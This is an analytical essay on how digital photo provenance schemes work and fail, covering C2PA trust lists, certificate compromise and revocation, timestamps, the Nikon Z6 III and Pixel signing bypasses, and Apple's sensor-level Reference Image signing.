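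If the validator requires certificates from any two of the ten issuers, the forger needs at least two compromised issuers in the same year. The chance of that is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ − 10 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹, or about 0.11%, some 45 times lower than the 4.9% chance that at least one is compromised. A verifier that accepts only one issuer for a given name faces only that issuer's 0.5% risk, however many others exist. Chrome did something similar for Google, with a short list of accepted issuers.

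These calculations assume that issuers fail independently, which is doubtful. Fox-IT found a script at DigiNotar containing the same boastful phrase that investigators had found after the Comodo attack, and someone who claimed responsibility for both attacks said he had also broken into GlobalSign and three other authorities. Issuers may also run the same software. If a shared flaw had a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing two issuers at once, it would roughly double the risk under the two-issuer rule.

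### Publishing every certificate

Certificate authorities could once issue a certificate for any domain without telling anyone. An essay at Codecraft Papers describes the remedy, Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit new certificates to public, append-only logs. Domain owners can then check the logs for certificates they never requested.

A log has to be hard to falsify, even for the company that runs it. Suppose it holds eight certificates. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing any certificate changes the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

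To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the fourth certificate's, the one covering the first and second, and the one covering the fifth to the eighth. The person checking hashes the third certificate, then combines the result with the three supplied hashes one at a time, in that order. If the final hash matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. The operator can't fake this inclusion proof without finding two inputs that produce the same hash.

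The proof that a certificate is in the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A billion is just under 2³⁰, so a log of a billion certificates needs a proof of about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, so an operator can't quietly delete an entry. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so outsiders compare the roots they receive.

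Browsers usually check a signed receipt from the log instead of requesting the inclusion proof. The log gives this receipt to the issuer as a commitment to add the certificate soon, and major browsers reject website certificates that lack receipts. Services called monitors read new log entries and alert domain owners when their domains appear.

If this system had been in place in 2011, browsers would have rejected the google.com certificate unless the intruder logged it. Google could then have found it shortly after 10 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began, instead of hearing about it from a user on 28 August. But the certificate would still have worked until someone noticed it and browsers stopped accepting it, so an attacker who was ready on the first day could have used it in the meantime.

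A log can expose a false certificate if someone checks it, but it can't prevent one from being issued. It can't flag false entries either, because a fraudulent certificate looks like any other. Google knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot one it didn't, but a small newspaper with no monitor might never check. The log is also little help against an impostor who registers a company under a name close to a broadcaster's, because the certificate does belong to that company.

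### Restricting and removing issuers

A domain owner can also limit who may issue certificates for its name by listing its chosen authorities in the domain's DNS records. Other authorities must then refuse requests for that domain. This check supplements the proof of control that web authorities already require. It would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who controlled the issuing servers and could have skipped it.

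The lookup does help when an honest authority receives a bad request, but only if the authority does it itself. According to *GTS CP*, the certificate policy of Google's authority, Google Trust Services, authorities have not been allowed to delegate the lookup to third parties since May 2024. If Comodo had made such a check centrally in 2011, a hacked partner could not have bypassed it.

Chrome's built-in list for Google was stronger because the browser enforced it, and a compromised issuer doesn't control the browser. This is hard to extend to every site, because an operator that loses the only key browsers will accept for its site locks its visitors out. A trust list can set a coarser limit by recording what each authority may certify. For example, if browsers had accepted DigiNotar only for Dutch government domains, attackers could not have used it to impersonate Google.

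The strongest measure is to remove an issuer from the list of trusted authorities, and browser makers have done this to authorities that nobody had hacked. In 2015 Google found in the public logs that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for Google's domains without permission. More failures came to light in 2017, and Chrome phased out Symantec's certificates by October 2018. Google and Mozilla dropped Entrust in 2024, after judging that it had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to keep its promises to improve.

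Browser makers couldn't stop trusting either company overnight without breaking a great many websites. For Entrust, Chrome set a cut-off date and kept accepting certificates that had been logged before then. It used the log's date because an authority could write a false one in the certificate itself. This approach suited an authority with poor discipline, but it wouldn't have suited DigiNotar, because nobody could tell its old certificates from the intruder's.

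### Who gets onto the C2PA Trust List

C2PA, a Linux Foundation project with more than 300 participants, keeps the trust list for Content Credentials. According to C2PA, an 11-member Steering Committee governs the project. Trust Over IP explains that a task force runs the conformance programme and the committee has the final say over it. The programme covers certificate authorities, as well as companies that make signing products or validators. Some of the companies that write the rules, such as Adobe and Google, therefore also make products that have to follow them.

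A certificate authority that wants to join C2PA's trust list signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence that it follows C2PA's certificate policy. A camera maker goes through a similar process for its product. C2PA lists an approved product publicly and writes the maker a conformance letter. The maker takes the letter to an authority on the trust list, which checks the organisation and issues the certificate. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the authority may also request hardware proof from the device, and it sets its own fee.

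An impostor from outside must deceive both C2PA and the authority, or persuade the authority that a forged letter is real, which is easy to check against the public product list. Someone who has broken into the authority doesn't need to deceive either one. The validation steps in C2PA's specification trace the certificate back to the trust list but don't check whether the product is on the list of approved ones. An intruder at one listed authority could therefore create a certificate for any camera maker, at any assurance level (the grade of the product's security).

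Golaszewski and colleagues found that makers largely vouch for their own products, although C2PA's *FAQs* describe stringent requirements. Scott Perry, who helped to design the programme, explained at a Trust Over IP meeting in May 2025 that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". He expected independent assessment to come later. C2PA has not commissioned an independent review of its specifications either. The certificate authorities are probably more trustworthy than the products, because some of them, including DigiCert and SSL.com, also issue website certificates and must satisfy the browser makers' auditors.

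Before this programme, C2PA had an interim trust list with looser rules. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, through the end of 2025 a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to be added to the list. C2PA froze the list on 1 January 2026 and now allows no new entries or updates. Read literally, the ban on updates prevents C2PA from deleting an entry whose key has leaked, although the issuer could still revoke the certificate. Certificates on the list keep working until they expire, and files signed with them before then stay valid under the old rules.

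Validators may use both lists as long as they tell users which one a file relies on. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a page written after the freeze, describes C2PA's Verify tool as still using the interim list. Verify could therefore fail to show a trusted signer for a picture from a newly approved camera, while passing one signed under the looser rules.

### The argument over a separate list

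C2PA keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities instead of accepting the ones browsers already trust. It argues that it has a different problem to solve, because it must make sure that only trusted parties can issue Content Credentials. This is a fair argument, since a web authority checks that the applicant controls a domain, which doesn't show whether a camera protects its key. Document signing also has separate lists, including Adobe's and the European Union's.

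A short list also reduces the chance that a trusted issuer is compromised. When Goedecke looked, the official list had 26 certificates. If 26 separate companies held them, the invented 0.5% annual risk per company would give a 12% chance of at least one compromise in a year. The risk is probably lower, since one authority can hold several certificates. With a hundred web authorities, it would be about 39%.

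*C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, a blog post about an earlier list, argues the opposite. It objects that C2PA asks people to trust its own list instead of the industry's shared Common CA Database, and doubts that the list's keepers would notice if a hostile actor altered the web page that carried it. Certificate authorities that want a place in the browsers' lists must disclose information about themselves in the shared database and keep it current, according to CCADB (2025).

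Each browser maker, not the database, decides whom to trust, much as C2PA does. C2PA could use a public record like the web's, in which outsiders can look up an authority and hold its owner to past commitments. The worry about the web page applies to any list a validator downloads, and C2PA could address it by signing the list with a key that validators already hold.

Another objection is that the list leaves some people out. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted. Anyone may implement the specification for free, but a developer who can't or won't go through the legal agreement and evaluation can't get a certificate from a listed authority. The developer's files will be Valid but not Trusted, however good the software is. C2PA lets a validator's user add other lists or accept an individual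 signer directly, so a newsroom can trust a freelancer it knows, but the public at large won't have done that.

Some lists name the signers themselves instead of an intermediate authority. Paquin's *Trust lists* describes a directory of more than 600 issuers of COVID-19 vaccination credentials. Its maintainers publish it on GitHub, where anyone can audit it, and check it daily with automatic scripts. An attacker who breaks into one issuer can forge credentials only in that issuer's name. IPTC's list of news publishers offers similar protection because it lists certificates individually. An intruder at one of its five accepted authorities could create a certificate in a broadcaster's name, but that certificate wouldn't be on the list. Naming signers works for hundreds of publishers or health authorities, but it would be unworkable for cameras if each one had its own certificate.

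### When a listed authority fails

C2PA has two ways to withdraw an authority. The gentler one is to set an end date on the authority's trust list entry. Each entry can have a start and an end date, and C2PA tells validators to reject any signature with a timestamp outside them. If the authority behind the flood picture's certificate fails in June and C2PA sets the end date to 31 May, a picture with a trusted timestamp from April stays Trusted, but one from July does not. If a picture has no timestamp, the validator uses today's date, so the picture loses its Trusted status however old it is.

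Choosing the end date is difficult. At DigiNotar, the first trace of the intruder was from 17 June, the intruder reached the certificate servers on 1 July, and the first known false certificates were issued on 10 July. If the logs had been altered, C2PA would have to choose the earliest date and stop trusting genuine pictures taken after it. An end date also works only if the intruder can't obtain a backdated timestamp. C2PA keeps a separate list for timestamp authorities, but the same company can appear on both lists, and DigiCert (2025) offers certificates and timestamps together. An intruder who controlled both services at one company could backdate a forgery to before the end date.

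The alternative is to delete the entry. C2PA warns in its security guidance that this invalidates every credential under that anchor, including the legitimate ones. This could affect years of pictures in a news archive, and the publisher would need other evidence of their age to keep them Trusted. Publishers therefore have a reason to add their own signature, under a different authority, when they first receive a picture.

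Neither measure works until validators load the new list, and a tool with an old copy will keep accepting forgeries. Validators that have the new list can also reject genuine pictures. C2PA lets cameras sign offline with certificates installed in advance, so a photographer in a flooded region could keep signing with a certificate from the withdrawn authority and learn only later that the pictures don't verify.

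### No public log of signing certificates

Both measures also depend on somebody noticing the break-in. C2PA publishes the approved authorities and products, but its specification's chapters on trust and validation don't require authorities to log the certificates they issue, and validators don't look for a log's receipt. If an intruder made a certificate in Nikon's name, Nikon would have no public place to look for it. The first sign might be a forged picture, as the first public sign of the google.com certificate was a warning in a user's browser.

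The web's logs already handle billions of entries, so size is no obstacle, and camera makers are well placed to monitor a log because they know which certificates they requested. The serious objection is privacy. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it issued. For example, a whistleblower who signs recordings with a corporate identity can't hide from the employer that provided it. A public log would let everyone else search for the names on certificates too.

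The privacy risk of logging a certificate depends on whose name it contains. A log entry for a camera model or a news organisation reveals little that C2PA or IPTC hasn't already published, but an entry for a named individual could expose a source. C2PA could therefore require logging for products and organisations and exempt individuals. Logging only a hash of each certificate would also protect individuals, and validators could still require a receipt, but Nikon could no longer search the log for its own name.

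## Anchoring a photograph in the device that took it

A certificate in a photographer's own name can put them in danger, and it depends on identity papers that a forger can now generate cheaply. It also does little to show an editor whether a camera recorded the scene, since someone with a genuine passport can sign a fabricated photo of a flood as easily as a real one. Phone and camera makers have therefore moved the anchor of trust into hardware, where a chip holds the signing key and the maker vouches for the chip.

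Hardware also scales better, because a chip can prove its origin automatically with a signature, while no certificate authority could check documents from everyone who buys a phone. This kind of proof is called attestation, a signed statement by hardware or software about the state of a device or program. According to C2PA's attestation specification, such statements can supplement or replace what a credential reveals about people and organisations. They can also give the type of device without identifying the individual phone.

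C2PA distinguishes explicit from implicit attestation. In explicit attestation, the picture's credential includes the device's attestation statement. In implicit attestation, a service checks the statement once and then certifies a key that only an authorised app on an authorised device can use, so every later signature from that key implies that the authorised app made it. Google's phones use implicit attestation.

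Someone still has to check the paperwork to confirm that a company applying for camera certificates really is Google or Nikon. After that, the verifier relies on the maker's factory to put genuine keys into genuine chips, and on the maker's software to sign only images that came through the lens.

### How a Pixel signs a picture

Google's Pixel 10 phones were the first to attach a Content Credential to every photo from the Pixel Camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe the design on Google's behalf. It works roughly like this:

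1. When the phone starts, its main processor begins a chain of checks that runs from power-on up to the operating system.
2. The camera app requests a new key pair from a separate security chip, the Titan M2. The chip generates the pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. The phone sends the public key to Google's certificate authority with an attestation. This covers whether the phone is genuine, whether it started a certified version of Android, how recent its security updates are, which app requested the key, and whether the key really is in the security chip.
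4. If all of that is in order, the authority issues a certificate for the public key.
5. The app takes a picture and the chip signs its credential. The app never uses that key again.

Using each key only once protects the photographer's privacy. If a phone signed every photo with the same key, anyone could compare public keys and link a picture posted anonymously to one posted under the photographer's real name. The certificate authority doesn't require a user account, and Google's policy forbids it to log details such as IP addresses that could tie a certificate to a person. Lynch and Hanna conclude that not even Google can link one phone's pictures to each other. It seems to follow that Google can't withdraw all of a phone's certificates together if it later learns that someone had tampered with the phone.

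The phone also supplies its own timestamps. A camera normally has to contact a timestamp authority over the internet, which is impossible without a signal. The Pixel 10 keeps a second clock in a secure part of the processor, so a user who changes the Android clock does not affect it. The phone synchronises this second clock while online and keeps it running offline for as long as the phone stays on. A verifier who accepts a Pixel photo taken offline therefore relies on Google for the app, the chip, the certificate and the time.

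C2PA has two assurance levels. Level 2, the higher, requires hard-to-forge evidence, rooted in hardware, that a genuine app on a sound device holds the signing key. Level 1 is for products that meet the programme's requirements without that hardware evidence. The Pixel Camera app has Level 2. Lynch and Hanna wrote that a mobile app could reach Level 2 only on Android, so an iPhone camera app could reach only Level 1. The levels grade how well a product protects its signing, not whether a particular picture is misleading.

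### The Nikon that signed another camera's picture

A camera can keep its signing key safe and still sign an image it shouldn't. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that added Content Credentials to its Z6 III. About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way round them, using a function that merges two exposures into one picture and can take one of them from the memory card.

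According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack owned two Z6 III cameras and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then had the signing camera merge that picture with a frame he had shot with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the result was the other camera's picture with a genuine Nikon signature. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker passed it.

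That result was easier to dismiss because a Nikon had at least photographed the graphic. Horshack then repeated the trick with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, which he had converted into Nikon's raw format. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that this was an exact digital copy of the generated image, so no lens had been involved.

Nikon's software had one route by which pixels that hadn't come from the sensor could be signed, so Horshack didn't need to steal the key or break any cryptography. Modern cameras have many functions that read old files and write new ones, and a designer has to check each of them for such a route. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse to merge unsigned pictures. Horshack suggested not signing merged pictures at all, which is simpler and would inconvenience photographers very little.

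Nikon suspended the service and emailed its users. It apologised, said it had confirmed the fault on 4 September, and said it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof of provenance along with Horshack. Even after the suspension, a camera that already had a certificate kept signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate, so a forger could keep signing by not connecting.

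Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a full fix would probably need new firmware, and Nikon had given no timetable for it.

### AI-made images with a Pixel's signature

Nikon could remove the faulty function, but the security researcher David Buchanan found a problem in Android phones that is harder to fix. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published on 25 August 2026, includes an AI-generated image whose credential describes it as an unedited photo from the Pixel Camera app. Buchanan also posted a video that YouTube wrongly labelled "captured with a camera". Buchanan chose to target the Pixel app because it had the highest assurance level C2PA awards.

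The weakness is in what the attestation covers. It shows that the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, is locked. It also shows that the phone started the maker's own software, and which security update that software includes. These checks work well against the usual way of modifying an Android phone, in which the owner unlocks the bootloader and installs different software. The attestation reveals the unlocked bootloader, so Google's certificate authority refuses to issue a certificate.

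An attacker can instead use a flaw to take control of the system after it has started. The bootloader is still locked, the phone did start the maker's software, and the update is as recent as before. Every statement in the attestation is true, so Google issues certificates to a phone that the attacker controls.

Buchanan agrees that even an attacker with full control of Android can't copy the private keys out of the Titan M2. But the attacker, like the intruder at DigiNotar, doesn't need a copy. The chip signs whatever the operating system passes to it on the camera app's behalf, and it can't distinguish sensor data from a generated picture. C2PA's attestation specification gives a trusted camera app on an Android phone as an example, and describes attestation there as implicitly proving that the image came from the sensor. That inference holds only while the software between the sensor and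 the chip passes on the real sensor data.

Lynch and Hanna had conceded something close to this in 2025, when they wrote that any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security patches. The design assumes that Google fixes flaws promptly and that its certificate authority can insist on updated phones. Buchanan gives three reasons to doubt that this is enough. First, when the article appeared, a published attack worked on fully updated Pixels. Second, governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile flaws that nobody else has found, and they are among the parties one would least want forging photographs. Third, cheap physical attacks on a phone's hardware work whatever updates it has. Buchanan adds that language models are helping people find flaws faster than Google ships fixes.

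Buchanan concludes from this that C2PA on Android is broken and that nobody can realistically patch it. The demonstration supports this conclusion when the attacker is determined, but the claim about patching is a little strong. Buchanan also reports that a Samsung security update stopped the physical attack on one cheap phone, though the attack still worked on Pixels. The attack is also limited because the forger needs access to a compromised phone for as long as the forging continues. However, each phone can sign many pictures, and the single-use keys that protect honest photographers also prevent anyone from noticing that fifty forgeries came from one device.

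Buchanan had told the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. The same day, the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from the video, presumably because someone at Google had removed it by hand. Buchanan then posted another video. Removing the label from one video doesn't stop the next one from getting it. More broadly, Google could refuse certificates to phones without the newest update, but that would shut out owners whose update is late and wouldn't stop the physical attacks. It could also refuse them to whole models, but that would shut out everyone who bought one.

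According to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026), Google had further extended its use of credentials by 2 September, and its Android messaging app could show how a picture, video or sound file was made. Sood stresses that the feature gives a file's history and doesn't tell users whether the content is real. That caution is fair when the history is accurate, but it helps less with Buchanan's image, whose history is false.

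### Apple signs at the sensor

In both the Nikon and the Pixel, the false pixels got in somewhere between the sensor and the signature. In September, Apple (2026) announced a design that moves signing onto the sensor itself. Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, produces a second version of a photo that viewers can compare with the photographer's edited version.

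Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how the feature works. Sam Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights group that has built its own tools for trustworthy photography, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Each sensor generates its own key when the factory first starts it up, and never releases the private half. Apple certifies the public half, and a factory record pairs the sensor with the security chip in the same phone. In Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which its firmware can't alter the pixels, and it signs the raw data before passing it on. Someone who has taken over the phone's operating system receives data that is already signed, and any change to that data invalidates the signature. Buchanan's method wouldn't work here, because the sensor's key signs only what the sensor records.

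Raw sensor data still has to be turned into a picture, though. Each pixel on a typical sensor has a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so software has to estimate the other two. If a green pixel lies between two red ones that read 100 and 120, the software might give it a red value of 110. This step, called demosaicing, changes the data, so the sensor's signature no longer matches the result. Other makers sign the picture after processing it, which is the gap that Buchanan exploited.

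Apple processes the signed raw data, which Apple (2026) calls a digital negative, on its servers. When the photographer chooses to "develop" it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data inside. The servers check that the sensor's signature is valid and that the sensor belongs with the phone. They then demosaic, adjust and compress the picture, and Apple's signing service signs it. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's assurance that outside experts can examine the software that does this.

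After development, the phone moves the negative to its deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the user restores it. A photographer who expects a dispute should restore it, because it's the only version with the sensor's signature.

Apple dates each picture with two timestamps from its own service. The phone fetches a new one about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest. Suppose the phone has a timestamp from 14:03, the photographer takes the flood picture at 14:10, and the phone gets another timestamp at 14:11. The sensor can't have signed the first timestamp before 14:03, so the picture was taken after that, and the second timestamp shows that the picture existed by 14:11. If the flood has cut the network for two days, the timestamps could be two days apart. The Pixel's offline clock is more convenient because it gives a single time, but Apple's method doesn't depend on a clock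 in the photographer's hands.

Apple criticises systems built on C2PA for attaching provenance only after capture, for tying pictures to a public identity, and for relying on the operating system's clock. Buchanan's demonstration supports the first complaint. The other two don't apply to the Pixel 10, which uses a new certificate for each picture and keeps its clock separate from Android, though they may apply more to other C2PA cameras.

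Gregory writes that, in addition to the sensor's signature, Apple uses an AI model to score whether the raw data has the physical quirks it expects from its sensors. If a camera's pictures drift too far from those expectations, Apple can revoke all of them. Apple keeps the model's workings private, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing them would help forgers. But the score is a probability, so the model will sometimes wrongly flag honest photographers. If ten million sensors were in use and the model wrongly flagged one in a million (both figures are invented), ten photographers would lose the verified status of every picture they had taken in this mode, and they could not examine the reasoning.

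Trust that used to rest on the phone's software now rests partly on Apple's servers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher earned $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, which the company described in July, before Apple announced Reference Image. A serious break-in at the signing service would be worse than a compromised phone because all Reference Images have the same Apple signature. Viewers couldn't tell forgeries from genuine images, much as nobody could tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from the intruder's.

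### Who can check, withdraw and refuse

A Pixel photo follows an open standard, while a Reference Image depends on one company's service. This difference matters most when somebody disputes a picture.

| | Pixel photo with a Content Credential | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone with a C2PA validator, on any system | Anyone with a recent iPhone, iPad or Mac, in Apple's Photos app or another app that uses Apple's interface |
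| Who can withdraw it | Google, one certificate at a time, or C2PA, by dropping Google's certificate authority | Apple, for one photo or for every photo from a sensor |
| Who can refuse it | Google's certificate authority, before the picture exists | Apple's servers, after the photographer has taken it |

A court or a newsroom can build its own C2PA validator and keep using it even if a company loses interest. In its launch announcement, Apple offers other developers a way to display Reference Images, but only on Apple's operating systems. Gregory writes that Apple built its signature to stay secure for decades. A court will be able to check that signature in twenty years only if Apple or somebody else still maintains software that reads it.

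The single company does better at withdrawing pictures. Apple controls both the list of withdrawn pictures and the software that consults it, so it can make the check compulsory. Nikon could only revoke its certificates and hope that other people's validators would look. Apple can also withdraw every picture from a suspect sensor, while outsiders remain unable to tell which pictures share a sensor. Google can't do this because it chose to make itself unable to link pictures. Apple's arrangement requires photographers to trust Apple with the information that links their pictures. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised this objection soon after the launch, pointing out that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

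C2PA keeps its trust list open to any qualifying certificate authority, so a camera maker refused a certificate by one authority can try another. This does little for a Pixel owner, whose camera app gets its certificates from Google. The openness helps makers and validators more than photographers.

Apple could refuse a picture after it has been taken. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), an early account from an August test version, described Apple as able to reject pictures from a sensor it suspects and to cancel that sensor's past authentications. The released version can also cancel them. A photographer who comes home with the only picture of an event could therefore find that Apple won't develop it, and no other company can. But 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came*, another August account, reported that people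 who receive a Reference Image can check on their own device whether it's still authentic, without revealing to Apple which picture they are looking at.

Separate schemes also make more work for anyone who handles pictures from many cameras. heise noted in 2025 that Sony was working with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters and Nikon with Agence France-Presse, and warned that the market could fragment. Apple has added another scheme, which will take time to spread. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, told Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) that people need both a new phone and the forethought to choose the mode. He still thought it significant that a company as large as Apple had taken up the problem.

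### A genuine camera pointed at a screen

None of this prevents someone from photographing a generated image of a flood on a good monitor. The sensor did record that light at that time, so its signature is correct. Before Apple's feature came out, Buchanan guessed that Apple's control over its own hardware would push forgers towards this attack. InfoQ reported that developers raised the same objection after the launch. Photographing a screen takes less skill than taking over a phone and doesn't depend on a flaw that could be patched.

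A forgery made by carelessly photographing a screen may show the screen's pixel grid. A 4K monitor has about 8.3 million pixels, so a 48-megapixel camera records each one with nearly six of its own when the monitor fills the frame. A slight loss of focus hides the grid. Gregory writes that the apps human rights groups and journalists use to take verifiable pictures have checked for photographs of screens for some time. Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud check does so too.

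According to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*, the sensor in some Sony cameras records 3D information along with the picture, as evidence that the camera faced a physical scene. Sony released a test version of its verification service for still pictures and planned to add video later. The idea is sound because a photographed monitor is flat, while a real street has objects at different distances.

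A single sensor can measure distance by comparing the view through the left half of the lens with the view through the right half. Nearby things shift more between the two views than distant ones. The shift on the sensor, relative to something very far away, is roughly the focal length times the separation of the two views, divided by the distance. With a 50 mm lens and views 10 mm apart, a lamp post 5 metres away shifts by 50 × 10 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1 mm, which is about 20 pixels on many cameras. A church 100 metres away shifts by 0.005 mm, about one pixel. The method should therefore easily distinguish a real street from a picture of one on a monitor. It will work poorly for a flooded valley seen from a hilltop, because everything is so far away that the real scene looks almost as flat as a screen.

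A newsroom relying on depth data needs to know what share of photographed screens and prints pass the check and what share of real scenes fail it. It could measure both with a few hundred pictures of monitors, prints, streets and landscapes, taken by people trying to beat the check. A pass rate for ordinary street photos alone would be little evidence of how well the check catches fakes. The camera also has to sign the depth data before any other software can alter it, or an attacker like Buchanan could fake the depth along with the picture.

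C2PA's attestation specification says that no system is foolproof, but that for some scenarios attestation can "markedly increase the likelihood that an image is of a real scene". That can be true even if some forgeries succeed. Suppose an editor thinks a flood picture is as likely to be fake as genuine, and that 30% of genuine pictures of this sort carry a camera credential. If only 1% of fakes carry one, then a picture with a credential is genuine with a probability of 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.01), or 97%. If forgery gets easier and 10% of fakes carry one, the probability falls to 75%, still well above the editor's initial 50%. If 30% of fakes carry one, it falls to 50%, and the credential is no longer evidence that the picture is genuine.

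These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on who is forging the pictures. Someone who mass-produces fake disaster pictures for advertising money probably won't bother to compromise a phone or photograph a monitor in a dark room, so the defenders have a point about most of what reaches an editor. An intelligence service that wants one picture to be believed will take the trouble, and nearly all of its fakes will carry a credential. The average figure is therefore badly misleading for the pictures that matter most.

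By the same arithmetic, an editor can infer little from a missing credential. If 1% of genuine photographers use Reference mode and almost no forgers manage to, the lack of a Reference Image lowers the chance that a picture is genuine from 50% to about 49.7%. An editor who treated unsigned pictures as suspect would mostly reject honest people with older phones.

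## Dating credentials and withdrawing them after a compromise

By the time a signing key is stolen, its owner has usually been signing genuine pictures with it for months. Withdrawing the certificate stops the forgeries, but it can also invalidate the genuine pictures' signatures, because the same key signed both and a signature doesn't show who used the key. A verifier therefore has to find out whether each signature was made before or after the theft.

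Suppose a news agency gets a one-year signing certificate on day 1. On day 100 a thief copies the private key from one of its servers. The agency notices on day 160, stops using the key, and has the certificate authority (CA) revoke the certificate the same day. A reader later finds three pictures signed with that key on days 50, 120 and 170. The agency must have signed the first and the thief the last. Either could have signed the one from day 120, because both were using the key then.

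### How a trusted timestamp works

The signer can write any date into a file, so the date has to come from someone else. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines a protocol for this. The signing software sends only a hash to a timestamp authority, so the authority never sees the file. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns them as a token. A verifier recomputes the hash, checks the authority's signature, and traces its certificate to a list of timestamp authorities that the verifier trusts.

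The token proves that the data existed by the stated time, but not that it was new, since anyone can get a fresh token for a ten-year-old file. In a Content Credential, the software signs the claim first and then gets a token for the signature. A thief who signs a picture on day 170 can't get a token dated day 50, because an honest authority only signs the current time. Leaving the token out doesn't help, because the validator then uses the current date, by which time the CA has revoked the certificate.

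What happens to the three pictures depends on whether the validator checks for revocation and on the date the CA gives for it.

| | Day 50 | Day 120 | Day 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps, but no revocation check | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Revocation check, but no timestamps | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both, with revocation dated day 160 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Both, with revocation dated day 100 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

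C2PA's security guidance describes the last two rows as a benefit of timestamps, which let an issuer revoke only the signatures made after a chosen date. Day 100 is the safer choice, but it invalidates the signatures on 60 days of the agency's genuine pictures. The agency can sign those again with a new key if it has independent records of which pictures it made. To choose day 100, the CA has to know that the theft happened then, and the agency's logs may be as unreliable as DigiNotar's were.

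All of this relies on the timestamp authority. C2PA accepts a token after the authority's own certificate has expired if the token's date falls within the certificate's life, and it doesn't require validators to check that certificate for revocation. Someone who stole an authority's old key could therefore date a forgery to day 50. C2PA could remove the authority from its list, but every genuine picture that relied on that authority would lose its date too.

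### Lists, queries and who learns what

A CA can announce a revocation in two ways. It can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of the certificates it has withdrawn. The verifier downloads the whole list and looks up the number it needs, so the CA learns only that somebody fetched the list. The CA can also answer queries through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends one serial number, and the CA returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

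An online revocation query is small and returns a current answer, but it shows the CA which certificate somebody is checking. This reveals little when thousands of cameras share the certificate, but when each picture has its own, as on the Pixel 10, the query identifies the picture, and the CA could learn which internet addresses are viewing a leaked photograph. C2PA makes the online query optional for this reason. It also tells signing software not to use revocation lists, because they can be large.

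Golaszewski and colleagues object to both choices, arguing that no provenance system is secure without revocation checks and that lists protect privacy much better than queries. They are right about privacy, and list size is a problem only for some issuers. An entry takes roughly 40 bytes, so a camera maker that withdrew 5,000 certificates would publish a list of about 200 kilobytes, less than one photograph. An issuer with ten billion single-picture certificates that withdrew one in a thousand would need 400 megabytes. A rule could require lists from issuers like the camera maker and something more compact from those that issue a certificate for each picture.

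C2PA prefers a third arrangement, called stapling. Just before signing, the camera or app queries the CA for the revocation status of its certificate and puts the signed response in the file. A reader's validator can then check the response without contacting anyone. The Content Authenticity Initiative goes further and concludes that, with timestamps, validators don't need to query revocation services when somebody views a file.

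That conclusion is wrong for the day-120 picture. If the thief made it, the thief's software queried the CA about the certificate and received a genuine "good", because nobody would discover the theft for another 40 days. A validator that relies only on this stapled answer will always accept the forgery, even if the CA later dates the revocation to day 100. C2PA lets a validator stop at the stapled answer or query the CA for more assurance, but only a query made after the CA revokes the certificate can catch this forgery.

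For a stapled answer, C2PA 2.3 accepts any timestamp earlier than the answer, which is sensible because a certificate that was good on day 60 was also good on day 50. For an answer fetched online, as in that later query, it requires the timestamp to fall within the period for which the answer is current, often a few days. Read literally, this rule rejects the day-50 picture when a reader checks it on day 200. C2PA almost certainly didn't intend this, because its security guidance says people can validate credentials indefinitely, even after an issuer revokes the certificate.

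### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon's flawed firmware, which let a camera sign pictures it hadn't taken, had been available from the day the signing service launched, so there was no safe period before the compromise. Nikon withdrew every certificate it had issued.

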